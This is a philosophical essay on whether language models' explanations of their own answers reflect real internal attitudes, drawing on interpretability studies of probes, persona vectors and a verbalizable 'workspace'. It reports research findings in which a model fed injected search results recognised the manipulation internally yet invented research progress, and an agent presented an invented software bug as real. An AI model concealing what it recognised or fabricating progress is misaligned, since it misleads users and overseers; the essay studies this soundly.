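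Rupert's main evidence comes from scientific practice. He has found no case in which cognitive scientists gave up the better model of their data because it clashed with armchair claims about persons.

Rupert argues against the idea that facts about persons, known without experiment, set the goals of cognitive science. A patient who asks a language model why it advised against a scan isn't doing cognitive science, and her question makes sense whether or not persons occupy a level of their own. Still, Rupert's argument has some force here, because the answer "because you had one last month" attributes a state to the model. If Rupert is right, we should accept that the state exists only if it appears in the scientific models that best explain the data. It is reasonable to apply this standard to a language model, and doing so again requires a criterion for states.

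### Seeing without inferring

A toy car near the eye and a real car far away can cast the same image on the retina, so the image alone doesn't determine which is there. The visual system has to get from patterns of light to edges and surfaces, and from there to objects at a distance. Psychologists describe the system as making inferences.

A woman who looks out of her window and sees her car makes none of these inferences. She has no beliefs about the equations that turn brightness into edges, and she can't use the intermediate results to reason about anything else. If someone asks how she knows the car is there, she says she can see it, and it would be strange to call her answer incomplete because it doesn't mention the edges.

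In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) use vision to argue that a system can have an ability that involves inference without itself inferring when it exercises that ability. So even though playing chess and writing code seem to require inference, the fact that language models can do both doesn't show that the models themselves infer. Gottlieb and colleagues don't reject all evidence from abilities. They hold that if language models think at all, they think only by association, where one thought leads to another without serving as a premise for it.

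The step from the 6-and-9 feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku to a sum ending in 5 would be a small inference if put into words. But the fact that something in the model takes this step doesn't show that the model itself does, just as edge detection in the woman's visual system doesn't show that she infers.

This helps the restricted reading account for omissions. If the transition is like edge detection, the model did nothing wrong by not mentioning it. But a critic can say the same about every other transition. Perhaps the advice against a scan also came from steps that nobody should credit to the model, in which case the model had no reasons for its advice.

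We can't use the comparison with vision to decide between these possibilities. In the woman's case, we know who the person is and roughly what she can do with the information her visual system handles, but we know much less about what a language model can do with the contents of its features.

Even for people, awareness doesn't settle which level a process belongs to. English speakers say "cute old purple house" and not "purple old cute house", but most of them couldn't state the rule. The encyclopedia entry suggests that we can still credit them with the ability to order adjectives, because they do it consistently. By the same standard, we can credit Claude 3.5 Haiku with the ability to add, whether or not we also credit it with the steps it uses.

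Gottlieb and colleagues want to know what language models do, as opposed to what their components do. They acknowledge that someone might ask whether "language model" here means the underlying model, such as GPT-5, or one of its many running instances. They hope the answer doesn't matter, but it matters quite a lot for self-explanation.

### The weights, the conversation or the character

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, discuss several things that might have a language model's mental states, if anything does. One is the trained model, which consists of an architecture and its weights, numbers that are learned in training and don't change in use. Another is a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. A third is a persona, the character the model presents, such as a helpful assistant.

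Suppose a clinic runs a language model as Nora, a brisk nurse, and instructs the model that Nora should discourage tests. A patient mentions that he had a scan a month ago and later asks whether to have another. Nora advises against it. Researchers then find three internal states that each influenced the answer and meet whatever criterion for attitudes we adopt. Whether a state is one of the agent's reasons depends on what the agent is.

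| Content of the state | Trained weights | This conversation | Nora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat scans seldom add anything | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| This man had a scan last month | No | Yes | Yes |
| The clinic wants its nurse character to discourage tests | No | Yes | No |

General medical knowledge is stored in the weights and is available in every conversation, so it counts for all three. But the weights contain nothing about this man. They don't change while he talks, and they also serve many people who have never had a scan. The belief about his scan exists only in this conversation, and Nora has it too because he told her.

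The clinic's wish is different because Nora, as the clinic wrote her, doesn't think of herself as a character, although the conversation can include the belief that she is one the clinic asked for. Similarly, the script can be an actor's reason for raising his voice, but it isn't a reason for the king he plays, who shouts because he is angry.

If the model explains its advice by saying "because you had a scan last month", the explanation is true of the conversation and of Nora but false of the weights. If the explanation doesn't mention the clinic, it leaves out one of the conversation's reasons but none of Nora's. The patient would surely want to hear about the clinic, which is a good reason not to choose the character as the agent when its writer has an interest in the answer.

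Beckmann and Butlin report three independent reasons from David Chalmers against choosing the weights: a model understood as its weights is an abstract object, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different settings that no single set of attitudes fits it. Hardware is no better a choice, because a company may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip can serve several conversations at once.

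Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, concludes that we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. He calls them quasi-agents, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. On his view, the same quasi-agent can survive a change of model mid-conversation. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance, which would not survive the change.

They also take the character seriously, partly because researchers have found that characters have a basis inside the network. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can give it a broadly "evil" character that shows up on unrelated topics. Directions in the activations, called persona vectors, help explain this.

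Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, looked for a more basic mark, one that distinguishes a model's own messages from other people's. They placed the same text in a conversation as the assistant's message, the user's message, or a system message, where a company usually puts its instructions. In 13 of 25 models, the activations distinguished the assistant's version from the others. Seven of these models could also recognise the message as their own. When asked who had written the text, one of the seven answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 if it was in the assistant's place and at most 0.07 elsewhere. The recognition disappeared when the researchers edited a few directions in each layer so that the assistant's message carried the mark of a user's message.

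The text in the assistant's place did not have to be the model's own. These models rely on a message's role, which Nora would share with any other character the clinic might have chosen. The mark is therefore evidence that a model can distinguish "I said this" from "you said this", but it doesn't favour the character over the conversation. It also suggests that if someone inserts a message in the assistant's place and asks the model why it said that, the model may well offer reasons for something it never said.

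### Does anything last long enough to have reasons?

If we choose the conversation, we assume that it contains an agent that lasts from one message to the next. Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* denies that there is such an agent. The paper is about whether language models can introspect, but its first argument would affect any explanation a model gives after answering.

1. Introspection takes time, so it requires a subject that persists while it goes on.
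2. A subject persists only if its earlier and later mental states have the right causal connections, such as memories and lasting beliefs.
3. In a conversation with a current model, the only such connection between one step and the next is the written record.
4. A written record isn't enough.
5. So current models have no persisting subject, and they can't introspect.

Zakharova takes the second step from Derek Parfit's work on personal identity, and the third and fourth from the philosopher Jonathan Birch. She illustrates the general worry with a fictional character's diary, which doesn't bring into existence a character with memories and beliefs, however rich it is. She allows that language models may have rich internal representations, but thinks there is no one for those representations to belong to. If she is right, a model's explanation "I advised against the scan because you'd had one"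 may correctly describe a real state of the model even though the "I" refers to no one.

Birch defends the fourth step with a story about doctors, which Keeling and Street quote at length in *What's it like to be a chat?* (2026). A patient is unhappy about seeing a different doctor at every appointment. The current doctor offers to keep full transcripts so that her successor will count as the same person, but the patient would rightly be unimpressed.

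Keeling and Street reply that the second doctor has a different mind from the first, whereas two running copies of a language model have the same weights and respond to a transcript in the same way. If the second doctor were an exact duplicate of the first, with the same memories and dispositions, it would be much less absurd to say the patient was seeing the same doctor. This reply seems right but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't cover conversations that pass between different models.

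Beckmann and Butlin dispute the third step because attention layers store results for later positions to use. By their figures, when Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than today's largest, processes the 101st token, it can use 64,000 links to earlier positions, one for each combination of 8 attention heads, 80 layers and 100 earlier tokens. Each link carries 128 numbers. So the later steps use the results of earlier processing as well as the words.

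A defender of Birch could say that these stored results add nothing to the record, because the same weights would compute them again from the same text. That is true, but it weakens the comparison with doctors, because a new doctor can't recover her predecessor's thoughts from the notes, whereas a copy of the model can recover the earlier internal states almost exactly from the text. Zakharova can still insist that this is the wrong kind of continuity for a subject, but she would need to say what the right kind adds.

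Keeling and Street give a more ambitious reply, which locates the character outside the model. They argue that the user and the model create the character together, much as two people do in a game of Dungeons and Dragons, and that the character is real because we need to attribute mental states to it to predict the conversation. On this view, the character can survive a change of model, but its mind depends partly on the user's brain. Some of Nora's reasons might therefore be in the patient's brain, and studying the model's activations would not reveal them.

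A reply based on Simon Goldstein's work does not require a shared mind. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions by looking at their internal representations and dispositions to act. In a 2025 paper summarised by Beckmann and Butlin, Goldstein and Harvey Lederman ask what entity would have these attitudes. They start from interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. To find the agent, we look for something whose behaviour can be predicted from a fairly simple and coherent set of attitudes, without dividing the system more finely than prediction requires. Goldstein and Lederman agree with Chalmers that the trained model fails this test.

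If we judge attributions of belief by how well they predict behavior, a single conversation is a good candidate for the agent that holds the beliefs. Attributing to the model the belief that a patient had a scan last month lets us predict what it will say to that patient for the rest of the conversation, but not what it will say to anyone else. Treating each forward pass as a separate agent would mean attributing the same belief again for every token, without making the predictions more accurate. This approach doesn't require us to establish that a subject persists before we attribute attitudes to it, because successful attributions show how long the agent lasts.

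Zakharova could answer that attributing beliefs to the character in the diary also helps a reader predict the next page. That is a fair objection to relying on prediction alone. Beckmann and Butlin suggest also requiring a representation that has the right content and plays a role in the processing. If the model's later advice depends on a stored representation of the patient's scan, the belief has a basis that the character in the diary lacks.

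A conversation with such representations is probably enough of an agent for self-explanation, though a person's survival over decades may well require more. The explanation usually follows the answer by a message or two, and it requires that the state behind the answer can still affect the report. But if the patient opens a new conversation the next day, with no record of the first, and asks why he was told not to have the scan, he is asking a different agent, which can only guess.

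## What makes an internal state an attitude

Even if a conversation with a language model is enough of an agent to have reasons, much of what happens in it won't be a reason for anything. The restricted reading therefore needs a way to tell the model's attitudes from the rest. Philosophers worked on this problem long before language models existed, because people also act on information that they don't believe in any ordinary sense.

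### Grammar and poison

English speakers can tell that "the cat sat on mat the" is wrong, and many linguists explain this by saying that speakers' minds store grammatical rules. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Stich, 1978) gives two reasons to deny that speakers believe these rules.

Attitudes differ from other internal states partly in access. People can usually say what they believe when asked, but most speakers can't state the rules of their grammar even when they try.

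The other is isolation from inference. Suppose a linguistics student believes that if a certain rule is correct, Chomsky is badly mistaken. Suppose also that her mind stores that rule. If she believed the rule, she would conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. She draws no such conclusion, because the stored rule affects how she handles sentences but doesn't combine with her other beliefs.

*Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (Evans, 1981) compares a rat that avoids a food that once made it ill with a man who believes that the food is poisonous. The rat's state only keeps it from eating the food. The man's belief could also lead him to hide the food from his children, serve it to an enemy, or eat a little each day to build up resistance, depending on what else he believes and wants. For Evans, a belief can serve many projects in this way, and it requires concepts that the believer can recombine.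 A man who can think that a berry is poisonous and that a mushroom is bitter can also think that the mushroom is poisonous.

Both tests can apply to a model that advises a patient against a scan. If the model believes that the patient had a scan last month, the same state should also affect its answers about his total radiation dose and when his results will arrive. Stich's test of access needs more adjustment, because he meant conscious access and nobody knows whether language models are conscious. The natural substitute is to ask whether the model can report the state, but this makes it harder to use attitudes to check reports, because what counts as an attitude would then depend partly on what the model can report.

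### Tacit knowledge

Evans was also interested in states that fall short of belief. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One speaker has learned the hundred sentences separately, while another has learned the twenty words and how to combine them. Both understand every sentence, but if an injury destroyed the second speaker's grasp of one name, she would stop understanding ten sentences at once.

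Martin Davies developed this idea into an account of tacit knowledge. On his account, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if a single component is a common cause of all the transitions that the rule describes. Only the second speaker has tacit knowledge of what each name means.

Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can have tacit knowledge in this sense. A network might complete sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" by memorising each prompt separately, or by using one component for every prompt about the Eiffel Tower. Its answers could be the same either way, but an intervention would show the difference. If one component handles all these prompts, changing it should change every answer about the Eiffel Tower without affecting answers about the Brandenburg Gate.

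Davies set two further conditions. First, a system's inputs and outputs must mean something, which is easy to grant for a system that reads and writes text. Second, inputs that are alike in meaning must share a physical property that the common cause can respond to. Davies thought neural networks fail the second condition, because the activations for "coffee" differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the activations don't have to be identical. Language models represent similar words with similar activations, and this can be enough to send them through the same processing.

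Budding's main evidence is a 2022 study in which Meng and colleagues edited facts in the language model GPT-J. They changed the weights in one layer so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, and then checked its other answers. These edits usually, though not always, carried over to paraphrases and left unrelated facts alone. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. She also reports that Hase and colleagues found that edits at other places in the network worked about as well, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the fact was stored where the researchers changed it.

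This is a good case for tacit knowledge, but tacit knowledge is less than belief. As Budding notes, someone can have tacit knowledge of a rule without the concepts needed to state it, and may use it only for a narrow purpose such as forming sentences. Some of her evidence may support a stronger claim than hers. She describes a model that was edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, and whose output then had people passing the Brandenburg Gate on their walk to the tower. The model seems to have combined the edited fact with another fact to answer a new question, which is the kind of integration Stich found missing in grammar.

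### A notion wide enough for a thermostat

Some philosophers think we should worry less about whether a machine's states are really beliefs. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants researchers to build systems that log an AI's most relevant attitudes over time. He argues that listing the AI's active concepts is not enough, because if *kill* and *humans* are active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know the attitude, since a system might represent the same proposition as a fact, a goal or a supposition.

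Chalmers divides attitudes into occurrent and dispositional. Occurrent attitudes are active at the time, and in a neural network they would be in the activations. Dispositional attitudes are usually inactive but can become active, and they would be in the weights. A sleeping woman's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional. A model that advises against a scan could have a dispositional belief that repeat scans seldom add anything, but that belief is a candidate reason only when it affects the answer.

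To avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, Chalmers introduces generalised propositional attitudes. These cover states that represent how things are or should be, even if the states aren't mental and their contents don't have the structure of sentences. A mouse's map-like representation of its surroundings counts. So do states of a thermostat, which represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70.

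If a thermostat has attitudes, it's hard to see which states inside a language model aren't attitudes. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the addition features for a sum near 92 and for a sum that ends in 5 both represent something that can be true or false. Even a feature that only makes a number a more likely output could be said to have the goal of producing that number. If all of these were attitudes, the model would have made a mistake by not mentioning them, and the restricted reading would excuse almost no omissions.

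A defender could answer that the temperature reading belongs to the whole thermostat, not to the metal strip inside it. Similarly, a feature's content would be the model's attitude only if the model as a whole used it in the right way. This restriction is sensible, but the thermostat example doesn't show what the right way is, so the defender still has to explain it. Chalmers himself says that defining the conditions for such attitudes will take some work.

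So the objection succeeds against anyone who uses this wide notion to decide what a self-explanation may leave out, but not against Chalmers. He distinguishes explanations for ordinary users from explanations for researchers, and is concerned with the second kind. A researcher looking for dangerous goals has good reason to search widely, while a patient who asks why a model advised against a scan needs a narrower explanation.

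### Four conditions for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose a narrower test for belief, with four conditions that a kind of representation in a language model must meet. Friedman and Duede (2026) summarise these conditions in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*.

- **Accuracy.** Representations of this kind are mostly true where we would expect the system to be right.
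- **Coherence.** They fit together. A model that represents "the shop is open" as true should represent "the shop is not open" as false.
- **Uniformity.** They occur across different subjects.
- **Use.** They help to produce the system's output.

The conditions apply to a kind of representation, so a model can still hold a particular false belief. They are conditions only for belief, because a goal can't be accurate or inaccurate.

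Researchers often look for such representations with a probe, a small classifier that receives a model's activations and predicts some property of the text. Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe on affirmative statements to tell true ones from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that it did not generalise to negated statements. A probe that classifies "Paris is in France" as true but misclassifies "Paris is not in France" hasn't found a general representation of truth. Friedman and Duede report that later studies found representations that generalise better. But a probe can detect information that the model never uses, and they also report that Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence on use unclear.

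Friedman and Duede object more generally that a probe that predicts "true" or "false" from activations can't easily separate belief from what philosophers call acceptance, which is treating a claim as settled for some practical purpose. A nurse may handle every blood sample as infectious without believing that any particular one is. Her acceptance guides what she does, fits with other things she takes for granted, and covers many samples, so to find out whether she also believes it, we would have to vary her situation. If the consequences of a mistake changed and the evidence didn't, she might stop treating the samples this way, but her beliefs about them should stay the same.

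They conclude that researchers attributing attitudes to a model should start with its behaviour across many settings in which the evidence and the stakes differ, and examine its internal states alongside that behaviour.

This is good advice about how to collect evidence, and Evans's example of the poison supports it, since we learn that the man has a belief by seeing what he does when his other aims change. But behaviour isn't enough to settle whether a model's explanations are accurate, because those explanations are part of its behaviour. The distinction between belief and acceptance matters less for the restricted reading than for a theory of belief, because people act on both. The nurse's true reason for wearing gloves can be that the sample might be infectious, whether the nurse believes this or only accepts it.

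The complaint about probes also doesn't apply equally to interventions, which can test the same internal state on many different tasks.

### Words that a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published the most extensive experiments of this kind so far, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They started from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that many specialised processes in the brain run separately and outside awareness, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace from which many of these processes can read. The researchers asked whether some of a language model's representations play a similar role, and took no position on whether models have experiences. Dehaene and Naccache, leading proponents of the theory, commented on the work in *Does Claude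 possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), and the researchers revised their report partly in response to the pair's questions.

They began by looking for representations that a model is ready to put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, works as follows.

1. Take the activations at one layer and one position in a text. Calculate how a small change to them would alter the final layer's activations, at that position and at every later one.
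2. Average the result over positions and over a thousand prompts. This gives a matrix J for the layer.
3. To read some activations h from that layer, multiply them by J. Then turn the product into a score for every token, as the model does with its own final layer.

The scores are softmax(W · norm(J h)). Here W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into tokens, "norm" rescales J h, and softmax makes the scores add up to 1.

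The second step averages over many texts because, in any one text, a state may be about to make the model say "spider" or may affect the output for some other reason. The average picks out states that tend to lead to "spider", now or later, even if the model isn't going to say it this time.

The method gives each token its own direction in the model's activations. About 25 of these directions are usually active at once in the middle layers, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. The researchers call this part of the model the J-space, referred to here as the workspace.

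In their main experiments, Gurnee and colleagues swapped representations of words in the model's activations. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detects it in the middle layers. When the researchers exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" and changed nothing else, the answer became 6. On 50 prompts that need an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the matching new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

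The model seems to use the middle step, "spider", before it has worked out the answer, "8". The researchers found that swapping the "spider" direction had its effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer directly, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth. They made this comparison to check whether the "spider" direction contains some "8", in which case swapping it would also swap the answer.

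The researchers then tested whether one representation could serve many purposes. Replacing the model's representation of "France" with that of "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the matching answer in 76 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of the 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with numbers.

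None of this shows that the workspace is special, because representations outside it might have the same effects. So for 90 prompts with an unstated middle step, the researchers found the model's representation of that step without using the lens. They split it into a part inside the workspace and a remainder outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected on 61 per cent of prompts, although it held only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation. Swapping the remainder did so on 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when they also stopped the remainder from affecting the workspace. Similarly, when the model had to name something it was thinking of, swapping the inside part put the new item among its five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder.

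### Whether the workspace marks the line

These results fit Stich's and Evans's criteria surprisingly well. The model can report what is in the workspace, combine it with other information, and use it for many tasks.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace. The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in. When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish. So the model's writing was guided by information about the language that it did not use in its reports. That information resembles the grammatical rules in Stich's example.

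The same thing happened when the model had to break lines of text at a fixed width. It placed the breaks correctly with no sign of a number in the workspace, and swapping numbers there made no difference. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared in the workspace, and a swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The workspace therefore doesn't contain all the information the model has about a text, and its contents depend partly on the task.

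There are three problems with drawing the restricted reading's line at the workspace, though that line would be convenient. Under it, a model's explanation would have to mention what was in its workspace and could leave out the rest.

First, the lens finds concepts, but an attitude needs a proposition. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that we can't tell from a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" how the model relates them. Chalmers raised the same difficulty with *kill* and *humans*. The lens also covers only concepts whose names are a single token, though the researchers have begun to extend it to longer phrases.

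Second, we can't tell from a concept's presence in the workspace which attitude the model has, or whether it has one at all. When the researchers told a model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied an unrelated sentence, "orange" appeared in the workspace, but its appearance there doesn't amount to a belief about oranges. In another test, they showed the model some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" became much more prominent in the workspace, but a separate measure of how the model represented the code, with the workspace part removed, hardly changed. The model seems to have imagined that the code was Python without believing it, so we would be wrong to infer a belief from the word's presence in the workspace.

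Third, the line would exclude some ordinary reasons. Suppose a user asks the model why it continued a passage in Spanish, and it answers "because the passage was in Spanish". That seems exactly right, yet the swap experiment suggests that the continuation didn't depend on the word "Spanish" in the model's workspace. Much of what people do for reasons is habitual. A bilingual shopkeeper who replies to a customer in Spanish because the customer spoke Spanish has acted for a reason, even if she did it without thinking.

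The workspace is therefore better as evidence than as a definition. If the workspace contains some content, and changing that content changes what the model says on many topics, we have good grounds to treat it as available to the model and not just to one of its parts. If a computation never uses the workspace, we have some reason to excuse an explanation that omits that computation, but we should first ask whether the computation resembles the shopkeeper's habit or the rat's aversion.

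### Can a report miss an attitude?

Using reportable states to check a model's reports looks circular. On the restricted reading, a state counts as an attitude only when the model can report it. It seems, then, that the model's reports can't omit any of its attitudes, so its self-explanations would be accurate by definition.

The objection is too strong because a model doesn't always report what it can report. The lens finds states that would lead the model to say a word in a range of contexts. In the current context, the model may say nothing about those states or say something incompatible with them.

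Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes on which people reasonably disagree, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its answer so that it appeared to choose the option it had previously rejected. The word "BUT" became prominent in the model's workspace, yet in 88 per cent of cases the model still argued for that option. Whatever "BUT" represented was absent from the model's argument.

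In another case, Opus 4.5 received false search results saying that Anthropic had closed the team that studies its models' internal workings. Its workspace contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that it had recognised an attempt to manipulate it. Opus 4.5 did not mention this in its reply, and described research progress it had made up. So a report can omit what is in the workspace. It can also name something that was never there.

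Making reportability part of the definition of an attitude still leaves some circularity, because it rules out attitudes that a model can't report under any circumstances. People seem to have such attitudes. A shop owner may sincerely deny that he distrusts his brother, yet count the till after each of his brother's visits, move the spare key, and check what his brother tells him about deliveries. If we ruled out distrust because he can't report it, we would miss the best explanation of what he does. Users would want to know if a model had attitudes it couldn't report.

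We can avoid this problem by defining attitudes without mentioning reports. Evans's test does this, since its only criterion is whether a state serves many projects in combination with the agent's other states. The shop owner's distrust passes the test, so his denial counts as a mistake. With attitudes defined this way, experiments can determine whether the model can report them.

In the workspace experiments, the researchers selected states for being easy to put into words and then found that these states also take part in reasoning, which the method did not guarantee. It doesn't follow that every state that takes part in reasoning is easy to put into words. The best evidence for this broader claim is the experiment on 90 prompts, in which the researchers found the middle steps without using the lens and still traced most of their effect to the workspace. But these were all steps that someone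 had thought of and could name, so a state like the shop owner's distrust would probably not have been among them.

Training could also produce agreement between reports and attitudes in the wrong way. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to give thoughtful answers about honesty whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for its reflections, but didn't train its behaviour on the tasks themselves. In a test where an agent had invented a software bug and then had to summarise its progress, the model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real. Words such as "honestly" and "truth" had become more prominent in the model's workspace, and when the researchers removed these and related words, the score rose to 0.22. This result is encouraging for honesty, and it strengthens the evidence that what a model is ready to say affects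 what it does. But a developer who trains a model to offer flattering explanations may also change the internal states we hoped to use to check those explanations. That change might make the explanations true, or it might only activate words that match them.

### Four computations

We apply the tests to four computations, beginning with the addition pathway that works out a last digit. It does well on Davies's test, because a single feature responds to 6 and 9 both in sums and in the year of a journal volume. But it does the same small job in each case, so it is more like the rat's aversion than the man's belief. Claude 3.5 Haiku also didn't mention it when asked. We don't know whether the pathway uses the workspace. The lens showed Opus 4.5 reaching 21, then 42, then 49 as it worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. But swapping numbers failed, either because the models handle small numbers elsewhere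 or because the lens has the wrong directions for them.

The second computation comes from the 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues that also examined addition. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which help produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This case is much like the spider example, so the Texas content is probably in the workspace and available for other questions about Texas. The Texas features represent only Texas. If we credit the model with the belief that Dallas is in Texas, as is natural, the link to Dallas has to come from the way the model uses those features.

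The third example is a rhyme. After "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens showed "fight" before the model had written any of the second line. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the plan had also affected the word before the rhyme. If this is an attitude, it is an intention, and tests for belief don't suit it, because an intention to finish a line with "light" isn't supposed to serve many projects. Friedman and Duede list conditions that the philosopher Williams uses for intentions in language models. An intention aims to bring about its content, can concern the future, and involves a commitment that resists reconsideration. The planned rhyme meets the first two, but the swap doesn't show whether the model would have kept to its plan when given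 a reason to change it.

The last is an attention head, one of the units that move information between positions. Some heads copy earlier text. If "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared once and the model reaches "Mrs" again, such a head finds the earlier "Mrs" and makes "Dalloway" more likely. It does the same with computer code or nonsense words, so it has no particular content that the model could believe. It may still be a common cause, in Davies's sense, of the predictions that fit the rule that what followed a word before will follow it again. Other heads carry the contents of the workspace from one position to another. When the researchers switched off the 1 per cent of heads that do this most, the model's rate of reporting a concept they had planted fell from 0.54 to 0.09. A head can therefore strongly affect a model's reports without being one of its reasons.

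| Test | Last digit of a sum | "Texas" on the way to "Austin" | Planned rhyme | Copying head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stich: open to report and inference | Neither shown | Used in inference; report likely | Affects other words; report likely | No |
| Evans: serves many projects | No, only supplies last digits | Likely | Unsuitable test for an intention | No |
| Davies: one cause behind a pattern | Yes | Likely | Unsuitable test for a single plan | Yes, for repeated text |
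| Chalmers: represents a fact or goal | Yes | Yes, if linked to Dallas | Yes, a goal | Doubtful |
| Herrmann and Levinstein: four conditions | Use shown; coherence untested | Use shown; the rest untested | Unsuitable test for an intention | No |
| Gurnee and colleagues: in the workspace | Unknown | Likely | Yes | No, though other heads carry its contents |
| Is it an attitude? | Probably not | Probably part of a belief | Possibly an intention | No |

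## When an attitude is what moved the answer

The man with the umbrella believed the forecast but may have acted only on his promise. A language model can likewise explain its answer by citing an attitude it did not act on. So after we have grounds to call a state an attitude, we still have to find out whether it affected the answer.

Suppose a bank uses a language model to answer "refuse" or "approve" to each loan application. Ruth earns £18,000 a year, and the model refuses her. Someone who suspects her income was the reason could be making any of three claims.

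| Claim | In Ruth's case | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The content can be decoded | Researchers can tell from the activations that her income is low | A correlation between activations and incomes |
| The model uses the content | Changing how the model represents incomes changes its decisions | Interventions on many applications |
| The model answered because of the content | With a different income state, it would not have refused Ruth | An intervention on Ruth's own application |

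In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) arrange interpretability claims on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. Its rungs, from lowest to highest, are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one. In a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers, they judged that readers could take about half of 186 claims as stronger than the evidence, often because of verbs such as "encodes". A self-explanation such as "I refused her because her income is low" belongs on the top rung, since it is about a single answer.

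### What a probe can show

Suppose researchers train a probe to predict applicants' incomes from the model's activations. If the probe also works on new applications, the activations carry information about income.

Being able to decode information from a model's internal states doesn't show that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't be evidence that the pond represents the word.

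An older experiment shows this in real networks. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense in new sentences, where guessing would be right half the time. The probes were right 78 to 83 per cent of the time, about the same as for networks trained on an equally large set with mixed tenses (80 to 83 per cent). Much of the tense information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. When networks started with random vectors, the probes were right only 60 to 63 per cent of the time.

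A probe can also succeed by detecting something other than its target. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe for grammatical category may be detecting which word is present. Likewise, a probe for income could depend on traces of the applicant's job.

The same gap appears in a modern language model, which is far more complex than those early networks. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give false answers about whether statements were true, and studied a probe for truth in the model. They split the model's activations into features and ranked the features twice, once by how much the probe relied on them and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

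The researchers then removed features and counted how many answers changed. Removing features that were high on both lists changed 13 per cent of the answers with 16 features and 27 per cent with 54. Removing equally large sets of features that only the probe relied on changed about 6 per cent, and removing random sets changed about 1 per cent. This result comes from one probe in one model, but the difference remained when the researchers ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half.

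Probes can miss causes too. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this in vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the activations at the objects' positions altered the model's answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. The reverse was true in the final layer, where probes could recover the count from those positions but changing the activations had no effect on the answer.

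### Ablation, steering and patching

A state has causal efficacy if changing it, with the rest held fixed, would change the answer. The definition comes from interventionism in the philosophy of science, which explains causes by what would happen if someone changed them. For a network, "the rest" means the input, the weights and any activations that don't depend on the state. Later activations must be allowed to change, because the state usually affects the answer through them.

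The simplest intervention is ablation. Researchers set some of the model's activations to zero, or to their average over many texts, and see how the answer changes. But the same activations usually carry several kinds of information, and ablation can interfere with all of them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example "The Colosseum is in". A model's activations for this text reflect that it is in English, that it states a fact about a location, and that it concerns the Colosseum.

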